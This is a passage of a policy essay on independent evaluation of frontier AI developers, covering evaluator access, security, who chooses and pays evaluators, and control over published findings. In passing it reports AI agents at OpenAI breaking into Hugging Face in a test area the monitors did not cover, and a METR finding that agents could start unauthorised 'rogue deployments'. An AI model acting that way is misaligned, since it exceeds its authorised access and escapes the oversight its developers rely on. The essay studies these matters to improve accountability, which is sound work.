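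The review mostly examined how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered and how well they recognised bad behaviour. METR's account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. This omission is substantial because an alarm is little use if nobody reads it in time. A three-week review also goes out of date quickly when the developer keeps changing its monitors.

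In their review at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in. Three researchers worked from a list of seven questions agreed beforehand. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They couldn't query the main model involved or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to reconstruct what happened from records OpenAI gave them.

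The records included roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. At five seconds per entry, three people working eight hours a day would have needed nearly 70 working days to read the message board alone. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of computing. Few non-profits could regularly afford this, so access to records is of little use to an evaluator that lacks the means to analyse them.

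The researchers estimated that the transcripts were missing around 10% of the agents' activity, and some of the surviving records did not match what the agents had done. Being at OpenAI helped with some of these problems. The researchers could ask OpenAI when they had doubts about how it had put together the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited.

The two reviews show that outsiders can do useful work inside a developer within a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence of what routine embedded evaluation would achieve. Anthropic's review was a pilot on one system, and OpenAI's followed an incident that was already public, which presumably made the review harder to refuse. In both cases the developer decided what the outsiders could examine.

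### Access is not evidence

An evaluator can have a desk at the developer, a company laptop and many transcripts, and still be unable to support any important conclusion. The headline of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes this point. Brookings, an American think tank, published the article in September 2026, soon after developers promised to let outside evaluators see their operations.

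In the OpenAI review, for example, the researchers could report what the agents did in the transcripts, but they could not rule out other behaviour in the missing 10%. Some gaps arose because sessions had restarted or ended early, so the missing part was not a random sample and may have been unusual. Without access to the model, the researchers also couldn't repeat the events to test their explanation.

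To use the material as evidence, an evaluator needs to know how the developer chose it, whether anything is missing, and what the evaluator would expect to see if the developer's claim were false. A second source also helps. An evaluator might compare the transcripts with network logs, or a manager's account of the monitoring with that of the engineer who gets the alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators may be better at spotting omissions because they can compare what the developer tells them with what they observe.

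Evaluators also need to know what a summary figure covers, because a figure that is accurate for one category of activity may not apply to another. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, yet the break-in occurred in a type of test that the monitors did not cover.

More access raises the chance of finding a flaw, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give evaluators too few resources or if the findings have little influence on decisions.

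### Why developers restrict access

The weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are probably a frontier developer's most valuable secret. Anyone who steals them can run the model, remove its safeguards and avoid most of the cost of developing it. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues discuss this case in their report for a task force at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The task force held three workshops in late 2025, and the report draws on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The report identifies seven kinds of security risk:

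- theft of the model
- theft of enough know-how to build a similar one
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safety controls
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- accounts that stay open after the evaluation ends

Few of the report's examples involve evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. LLaMA is the closest case, and it shows the danger of sending researchers a copy of a model more than the danger of letting them examine one on the developer's servers. Concern about deeper access still has some basis, because researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities, which are part of AL2.

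Trade secrets are harder to protect than files. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. On-site evaluators may overhear conversations or see projects they were not supposed to see, and employees may tell them things they haven't told their managers. Evaluators would probably consider some of this the main benefit of working on site.

Developers also worry that an evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, for example. A developer that volunteers for a thorough review therefore takes a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. If enough developers decline reviews for this reason, evaluators will get less voluntary access.

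### Replies to the objections

On-site work addresses part of the security objection. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and if those credentials give deep access, an attacker who stole them could do a lot of damage. Inside the company, evaluators can use the developer's computers in a locked room, and the developer can log everything they open. European Central Bank inspectors already work in secured offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, the other side's experts may have to read source code on a secured computer and leave without a copy.

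Developers can also limit what evaluators do after an evaluation. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules like this, an embedded evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an ordinary employee, who may be able to join one directly.

The RUSI task force proposes a matrix that roughly rates the severity of each of the seven risks for six types of access. It also matches the risks to technical, procedural and contractual controls, and says whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. Hurel and colleagues want the field to agree on common terms for levels of access, develop shared standards for securing it, and update both as threats change. They conclude that access should be protected in ways suited to each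 evaluation rather than restricted across the board.

This is sensible, and it suggests that risk doesn't depend only on how deep the access goes. An account that nobody remembers to close is a problem whether access is black-box or deeper. But the report explicitly does not define sufficient access, so it can help a developer decide how to give an evaluator access safely, but not how much the evaluator needs. A developer could adopt all of its controls and still offer very little access.

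Security measures can also interfere with the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too. They keep some test questions private, because a model that has seen the answers in training will get a meaninglessly high score. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers, with the developer logging every prompt, may reveal those questions to the developer. Technical tools could in principle protect both sides, for instance by running tests in a sealed computing environment that neither can look into. According to *Expanding External Access*, these tools are not yet efficient or convenient enough for large-scale use.

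The answers to the legal objection are weaker. Developers and evaluators can agree on how to handle a court order, and the developer can check a report for errors and sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but a developer could use one to bury the findings the public most needs. They concede that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an evaluation that could never embarrass the developer would not reassure anyone.

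Security is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's own servers and a fair reason to be careful with output probabilities, but a poor reason to refuse an evaluator a larger computing budget for tests it is already allowed to run. It doesn't explain short testing windows well either. A second or third week gives a dishonest evaluator a little longer to steal something, but it mainly takes up staff time and may delay the launch, so a developer that offers five days of testing is probably protecting its launch date more than its secrets. The earlier prediction that developers would control inputs such as staff, premises and scope fits the record so far, and most of those controls do protect secrets.

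## Selection and payment: who chooses the evaluator and who funds it

A developer usually decides which evaluators to let in, and whether to pay them, before it decides how much they may see. Both decisions mainly affect r, the chance that an evaluator reports a flaw it has found, and they can lower r even if nobody asks the evaluator to hide anything.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can shop around for a favorable report. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency would try another. Shopping distorts what the public sees even if every evaluator is honest, because honest experts disagree. Suppose each of three evaluators independently has a 30% chance of giving a particular flawed model a clean report. A developer that hires one of them gets a clean report 30% of the time.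 If it can try all three in private and publish the report it likes best, it gets a clean one 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

Frontier developers can't shop around much for evaluators at the moment. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, many of which concentrate on particular risks, so a developer looking for a biology test has few to choose from. Most reformers want many more evaluators, which would make shopping around easier if developers still choose their own.

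### How auditors come to agree with their clients

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) identifies three threats to the independence of American auditors, which are that managers hire and fire them, that they take jobs with their clients, and that their firms sell the same clients other services. Earlier research had found that companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. Studies have not settled whether large firms resist pressure from clients better, as DeAngelo expected, and Moore and colleagues point out that a partner's career may depend on one client even if the firm doesn't.

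Moore and colleagues think few auditors knowingly sell their opinions. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and check the evidence against it more severely, while sincerely believing they are being fair. The researchers call the gradual result "moral seduction". An auditor might let a client use an accounting method that the rules barely allow. A year later the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. By the fourth year the auditor and client may be hiding the problem together. An evaluator that accepts a weak safeguard for one model could get into the same position when the developer proposes a slightly weaker one for the next.

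People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make a biased proposal themselves. This is a problem for auditors, who mostly judge figures the client has prepared. It may also affect evaluators more when they review a developer's own risk report, as METR did for Anthropic, than when they run a new test.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said. When the SEC held hearings in 2000, the accounting industry replied that nobody had evidence of a single audit tainted by consulting work. But unconscious bias could affect an audit without leaving evidence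 such as incriminating emails.

The evidence from real audits was weaker. Moore and colleagues conceded that there was only indirect evidence that hiring and firing decisions made audits worse, and studies of consulting fees disagreed. Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier. The debate lacked an experiment that changed who chose and paid real auditors until one began in India three years later.

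### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally the factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

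Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. For these plants, in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
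- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what plants actually discharged under both systems. The dust figures below are for suspended particulate matter, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

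| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors' dust readings just under the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Repeat dust readings just under the limit** | 19% | 14% |
| **Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit** | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have favoured numbers just below the limit because these made a plant look compliant but not remarkable.

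Assignment, central payment and checking together cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement was therefore not just the result of better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution (0.30), and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cleaned up the most, but many were still over the limit, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimated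 overall reduction, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable however often somebody checked the readings. Without checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If the fee were too low, even an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the samples. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that pay probably had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

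### What carries over to AI

Most of the Gujarat result depended on pollution having an agreed measure. The dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams using the same equipment on the same chimney should get similar readings. Nobody has an equivalent unit for how much a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A second evaluator may get a higher score because the first was careless, or because the second had a better harness or a larger budget.

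Paying AI evaluators for results that match a repeat test could backfire, because it would reward those who used the standard method and penalise one that found something the checkers had missed. This could work for fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. For red teaming, a second team could at least confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it described and that the transcripts support its conclusions, provided the developer keeps the same model version available.

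Random assignment would also be harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all certified to do much the same work. A lottery among all AI evaluators might send hacking specialists to assess a biological risk, so each draw would have to be limited to the two or three organisations qualified for the job.

The plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on truthful reports. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, almost 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at some point in the year before the experiment. A truthful report about an AI model will change less if nobody who receives it has comparable power to act on it.

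Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that they were inventing numbers, and surprise visits deter that well. An AI evaluator is more likely to go wrong over a judgement, such as whether a model's success on a task counts as cheating. The experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that rewards for objectivity do little to reduce bias in such judgements. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer probably carries over better to AI evaluation, because it removes the relationship that causes the bias.

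Gujarat already had auditor certification, limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports, but auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. A scheme that approves AI evaluators but lets developers choose among them could fail in the same way.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors to read their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

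Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Their comparison amounts to:

effect of the switch = (Moody's rating − S&P's rating before July 1974) − (Moody's rating − S&P's rating afterwards)

Before the switch, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. Afterwards the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings rose, on average by about a fifth of a rating category. That saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

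A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those paid by investors. Perhaps the fees paid for better analysis, or issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired. If so, having the client pay raised d, the chance of discovering a problem, even if it also tended to lower r.

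Payment by investors can also bias ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the paying client's position influenced participants' ratings. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, would like it to have a good rating. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who would presumably notice an inaccurate rating. So having someone other than the AI developer pay for an evaluation isn't enough to remove the conflict of interest, because that payer may also want a particular result.

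### Who pays AI evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the study that counted the evaluations in system cards, also traced the funding behind the external ones. It found that developers fund some of the evaluators whose work they cite. The rest of the money comes from a small, recurring set of charities, companies and governments. The funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. Because the study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, it may have missed some payments from developers.

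METR refuses money from AI developers and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It relies on other donations, including some from foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that part of its job is to judge developers' own safety arguments, which are getting more complex. METR therefore has to compete with developers on pay for people they would also like to hire.

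Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes a respectable argument for the opposite policy. It argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. An evaluator that works for free subsidises some of the richest companies in the world and, unless donors are unusually generous, will do fewer tests than it could. The Gujarat audits are a warning against cheap audits as well as client-paid ones.

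Evaluators who work unpaid can still publish unfavourable findings. In early 2026 METR, which refused fees, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would operate without authorisation. It thanked the companies for more access and editorial independence than outside evaluators had had before. One report can't show that refusing fees made METR frank, and all four companies had agreed to take part.

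*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions for themselves, covering pay that depends on the outcome and when an evaluator should step aside.

### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that other leading models had scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

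According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. That set was still being finalised in January 2025. Epoch AI could test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got it only shortly before the o3 launch.

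More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Most thought that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to the complaint on the forum LessWrong that started the dispute, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu replied in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He blamed a contract that prevented it from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch AI later added that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, presumably without naming OpenAI.

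Anyone who saw o3's record score in December had no easy way of knowing that OpenAI already had most of the answers. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch AI made them easier. The holdout set was a sensible remedy because it didn't require anyone to trust OpenAI, but it came after the announcement.

Developers may be tempted to inflate their models' scores on FrontierMath, which measures an ability they like to advertise, but to lower them on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that owned the questions in a bioweapons test could train its model to fail those questions, and the low score would then be no evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability.

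### Dependence without fees

METR takes no cash from developers but uses a significant amount of free computing from them, as tokens for running their models. Adan and colleagues consider a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider to be only partly so, because the provider may withdraw them. Losing credits partway through a long series of tests could disrupt an evaluator's work.

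With enough donations, an evaluator could buy all its computing at the normal price, but it would still depend on the developer because it couldn't buy access to unreleased models or to the internal records of released ones. This privileged access is the most valuable thing a developer has to offer.

Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Moore and colleagues think that hardly anything ties an auditor to a client more closely than exchanging staff, as Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still own shares they can't yet sell, and that others may hope for a job there later. Someone who leaves a developer brings knowledge that the evaluator badly needs, and can declare any shares or eventually sell them. But an evaluator who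 hopes to join a developer has a reason to please it that policies on fees don't address.

Even an organisation's savings can create a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Support Us* discloses that the organisation keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. This is probably a minor matter for a research group that mostly publishes data, but it would look worse for an organisation whose reports could delay a product. Epoch AI also tries to charge industry partners at least as much as consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidise them.

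Relying on a few donors is a different weakness. If one large foundation loses interest in AI, several evaluators may have to cut back at the same time. Donors to this field also tend to think advanced AI is dangerous, so an evaluator may feel, without being told, that an alarming result will make next year's fundraising easier. METR's downward correction for GPT-5.4 is at least one case of an evaluator reporting a less alarming result.

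### The charge of ideological closeness

Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry that AI will cause a catastrophe.

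The examples concern individuals' ties to AI developers. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in to Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR answered that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing what models can do.

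The answer about dates is a good defence of the investigation itself, but a weaker defence of how it looks, and accountants treat appearances as part of independence. Under the SEC's 2000 standard, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it couldn't judge impartially. A reader might accept everything in the Hugging Face report and still prefer that somebody else had written it. The answer about expertise is true, but the auditors who understood Enron best had expertise too, and it didn't make them independent.

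The two charges imply opposite biases. Friends at the developers might make an evaluator lenient, while a belief that AI threatens humanity might make it alarmist. These biases don't cancel out, since an evaluator could be lenient about its friends' company and alarmist about a rival. Some people who worry about extinction think evaluators are far too accommodating. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. This is an objection to the evaluator's role, and would apply equally to an evaluator with no friends in the industry.

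Other possible evaluators have interests of their own. A contractor such as Booz Allen may have no connection with effective altruism, but it wants to keep its clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A competitor would have no reason to be lenient, but it could benefit from exaggerating its findings and learning how the model worked. Some people told Curi that this arrangement was unlikely because competition is so fierce.

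If everybody who understands frontier models has some allegiance, it makes sense to use evaluators with different allegiances. When METR, a government institute and a commercial security firm all reach the same finding, it is hard to attribute that finding to any one network of friends.

### Four ways of paying

| Who pays | What the evaluator has reason to do | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer under evaluation** | Please the developer, keep the price down and win the next contract | Lenient reports, or reports that the developer has shopped for |
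| **Philanthropic donors** | Work on the risks that donors care about | Donors share the same views, or lose interest |
| **Government** | Follow official priorities | A new government changes the priorities or cuts the budget |
| **A pooled fund** | Satisfy whoever runs the fund | Contributors gain influence over the fund, or stop contributing |

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, as they fund the national bodies that maintain scientific measurements, and that the law should protect publicly funded institutes from the developers they examine. The law would also need to protect them from ministers, who may want a domestic company to do well. Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to keep even the body that approves evaluators at a distance from government, because of political changes, funding restrictions and salary caps. Salary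 caps would be a particular problem in this field because public bodies would have to compete for staff with companies such as OpenAI.

In a pooled fund, developers still pay, but into a common pot that somebody else spends. An early example came after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, when more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which each would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their 2025 estimate. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate any that had worked with one company for too long. The outside investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, so even $10 million would cover the computing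 for 25 investigations of that size.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter version:

- The law would compel developers to pay, with fees that reflect the amount and difficulty of the work.
- An administrator would choose an evaluator for each job, looking at competence before price. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the administrator.
- A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement.
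- Evaluators would get their money for completing agreed stages of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures.
- The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

The plan bars bonuses for finding failures because an evaluator that earned more for each flaw would have a reason to report trivial ones. Developers would then have an excuse to ignore the whole list. The reserve for repeat tests is the closest thing in the plan to Gujarat's surprise visits.

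Existing schemes show that a company can pay for scrutiny without choosing who carries it out. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their products, and the regulator still decides whether the drugs are safe enough to sell. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to investigate a firm and send the firm the bill. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the trust needs periodic top-ups, which only Meta provides.

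A voluntary fund for AI would have the same weakness on a larger scale. If five developers contributed equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. The developers also share some interests, such as avoiding launch delays. Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, and have an independent non-profit run it with advice from industry and civil society. This would be quicker to set up than a fund that needs legislation, but developers would have more opportunity to shape the rules. A voluntary fund also couldn't make a developer give access to an evaluator it hadn't chosen.

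## Reporting: who controls the findings and what follows from it

Even an evaluator chosen and paid by a central fund needs to know what it may publish. Contractors normally promise to keep what they learn about a client confidential, and in most businesses this is harmless. The public loses nothing, for example, when a payroll firm keeps its client's salaries secret. But an evaluator's most important finding may be both a secret that embarrasses the client and a warning that other people need.

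Timing makes this conflict sharper than the ones over access and payment. When a developer limits what an evaluator may see, nobody knows the result yet, so the limit may hide good news as well as bad. But the developer knows the findings once the report is finished, so a right to block publication lets it release reassuring reports and withhold the others.

Some details have to stay secret. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, gives three examples: test questions about weapons, techniques for breaking a model's safeguards, and questions that later models might learn from if they were published. It recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. But the details that need protecting are mostly about how the evaluator ran the test, so an evaluator can usually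 report that the safeguards failed without printing the prompt that defeated them. Trade secrets are different, because the developer can judge better than the evaluator what a competitor could use.

### Four powers over a report

A developer can have four powers over an evaluator's report, which differ in who makes the final decision and in what happens if the developer never replies.

| Power | What the developer may do | If the developer never replies |
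|---|---|---|
| **Advance review** | Read the draft and point out mistakes, which the evaluator may or may not correct | The report comes out |
| **Redaction** | Remove agreed kinds of secret from the text | The report comes out in full |
| **Approval** | Decide whether the report may come out at all | The report does not come out |
| **Veto** | Stop a report that would otherwise come out | The report comes out |

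The right to approve a report before publication is the most convenient power for a developer with something to hide. Unlike a veto, it lets the developer delay the report without ever deciding to refuse it, by asking for changes until the model has been on sale for months and nobody is interested any more.

Charnock and colleagues would put a time limit on advance review and give the developer only a narrow right of redaction. This right resembles one proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under his proposal, a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" needs a careful definition, since it could otherwise cover a serious flaw discovered a week before a launch. Charnock and colleagues usefully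 suggest that the evaluator indicate whether any redaction is material to its conclusions.

The exit clause they discuss amounts to a veto, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the evaluation. That information can change how readers judge the model. Suppose again that one model in five has a serious flaw and that the evaluator finds 80% of such flaws. The developer blocks every report of a flaw, and also blocks one clean report in ten for ordinary reasons such as trade secrets. If readers know that the developer blocked a report, they should put the chance of a flaw at about 67%. If they never learn that the evaluation took place, they have no reason to change their estimate from 20%.

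Readers will draw this conclusion only if they know a report was due. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely stating that an evaluation took place could create a false sense of security, because people may take a developer's willingness to be examined as a good sign.

### Publication rights in clinical trials

A drug company often contracts hospital researchers to recruit and treat the patients in a trial. The company wants to sell the drug, the researchers know how the trial went, and the people who may later take the drug are not party to the contract.

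Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined who controlled trial results in *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (2006). They compared the protocols (the detailed plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee) of 44 industry-initiated trials with the resulting articles. Committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved these trials in 1994 and 1995. The researchers then read another 44 protocols from 2004. The table combines their figures with the 2004 breakdown from the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006).

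| | 1994–95 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript** | 22 (50%) | 27 (61%) |
| **Other constraints on publication** | 18 (41%) | 14 (32%) |
| **No constraint described** | 4 (9%) | 3 (7%) |

A sponsor that owns the data hardly needs a right to approve publication, because the researchers cannot publish without the data. Other constraints included the sponsor's right to review the manuscript and a requirement that it represent the sponsor's views. Sponsors could also cause delay in many ways, such as demanding new analyses if they disagreed with the researchers' own, saying they could not afford the analyses, or waiting for a patent. In 16 of the older trials, the sponsor could look at the results as they came in, and in another 16 it could also stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published articles mentioned any of these arrangements.

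The study shows what sponsors were able to do, but not how often they did it. Gøtzsche and colleagues selected the 44 older trials because each had led to a publication, so the sample excluded any trial that a sponsor had kept entirely unpublished.

A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 trial protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Yet 60% of company-sponsored trials were published in a journal, the same share as for trials that researchers sponsored with some help from industry. The main worry is that the unpublished 40% had worse results, which cannot be determined by counting articles.

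Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the right to disapprove separately from the right to review, but the wording in the protocols was too ambiguous to do so. In 25 of the articles, the authors' statements suggested that nobody had restricted publication, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained a restriction.

A later Danish study shows that the difference matters. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, obtained documents for 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Publication was restricted in 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten that it partly sponsored. Sponsors could review manuscripts in 30 of the 42 trials. Researchers could ignore the sponsor's comments in 14 of these and had to comply with them in 13. Researchers who have to comply with a sponsor's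 comments in effect need its approval, whatever the contract calls it. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

Drug trials have one protection that most AI evaluations lack. A company has to submit trial results to a regulator to get a drug approved, so an official may read results that no journal publishes. If an AI developer blocks an evaluator's report, the findings may never reach an official.

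Gøtzsche and colleagues wanted protocols and publication agreements on a public register. This would suit AI evaluation well, because if developers and evaluators registered each evaluation when it began, outsiders would notice when a report never appeared. Medical journals can also refuse an article if the sponsor controlled the authors' right to publish. AI evaluation has no equivalent of these journals, but evaluators can jointly refuse work on such terms, and the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions could serve this purpose.

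### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. In one of them the evaluator appears as the "Supplier", a word that fits the comparison with outsourcing rather well. The main terms are these:

- Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement.
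- The evaluator may use its work for research and non-commercial publication, but has to submit anything it wants to publish to OpenAI for review and written approval.
- Whatever a non-public model produces is confidential, and so is any work the evaluator created by using one. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots.
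- Another excerpt is more relaxed. The duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and results from a version that is generally available to the public do not need approval.

These terms expressly give OpenAI two of the four powers, advance review and approval. The excerpts have no separate clauses on redaction or veto, but OpenAI can achieve much the same effect by withholding approval until the evaluator removes a passage, or by withholding it permanently. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's reply and do not limit its grounds for refusal.

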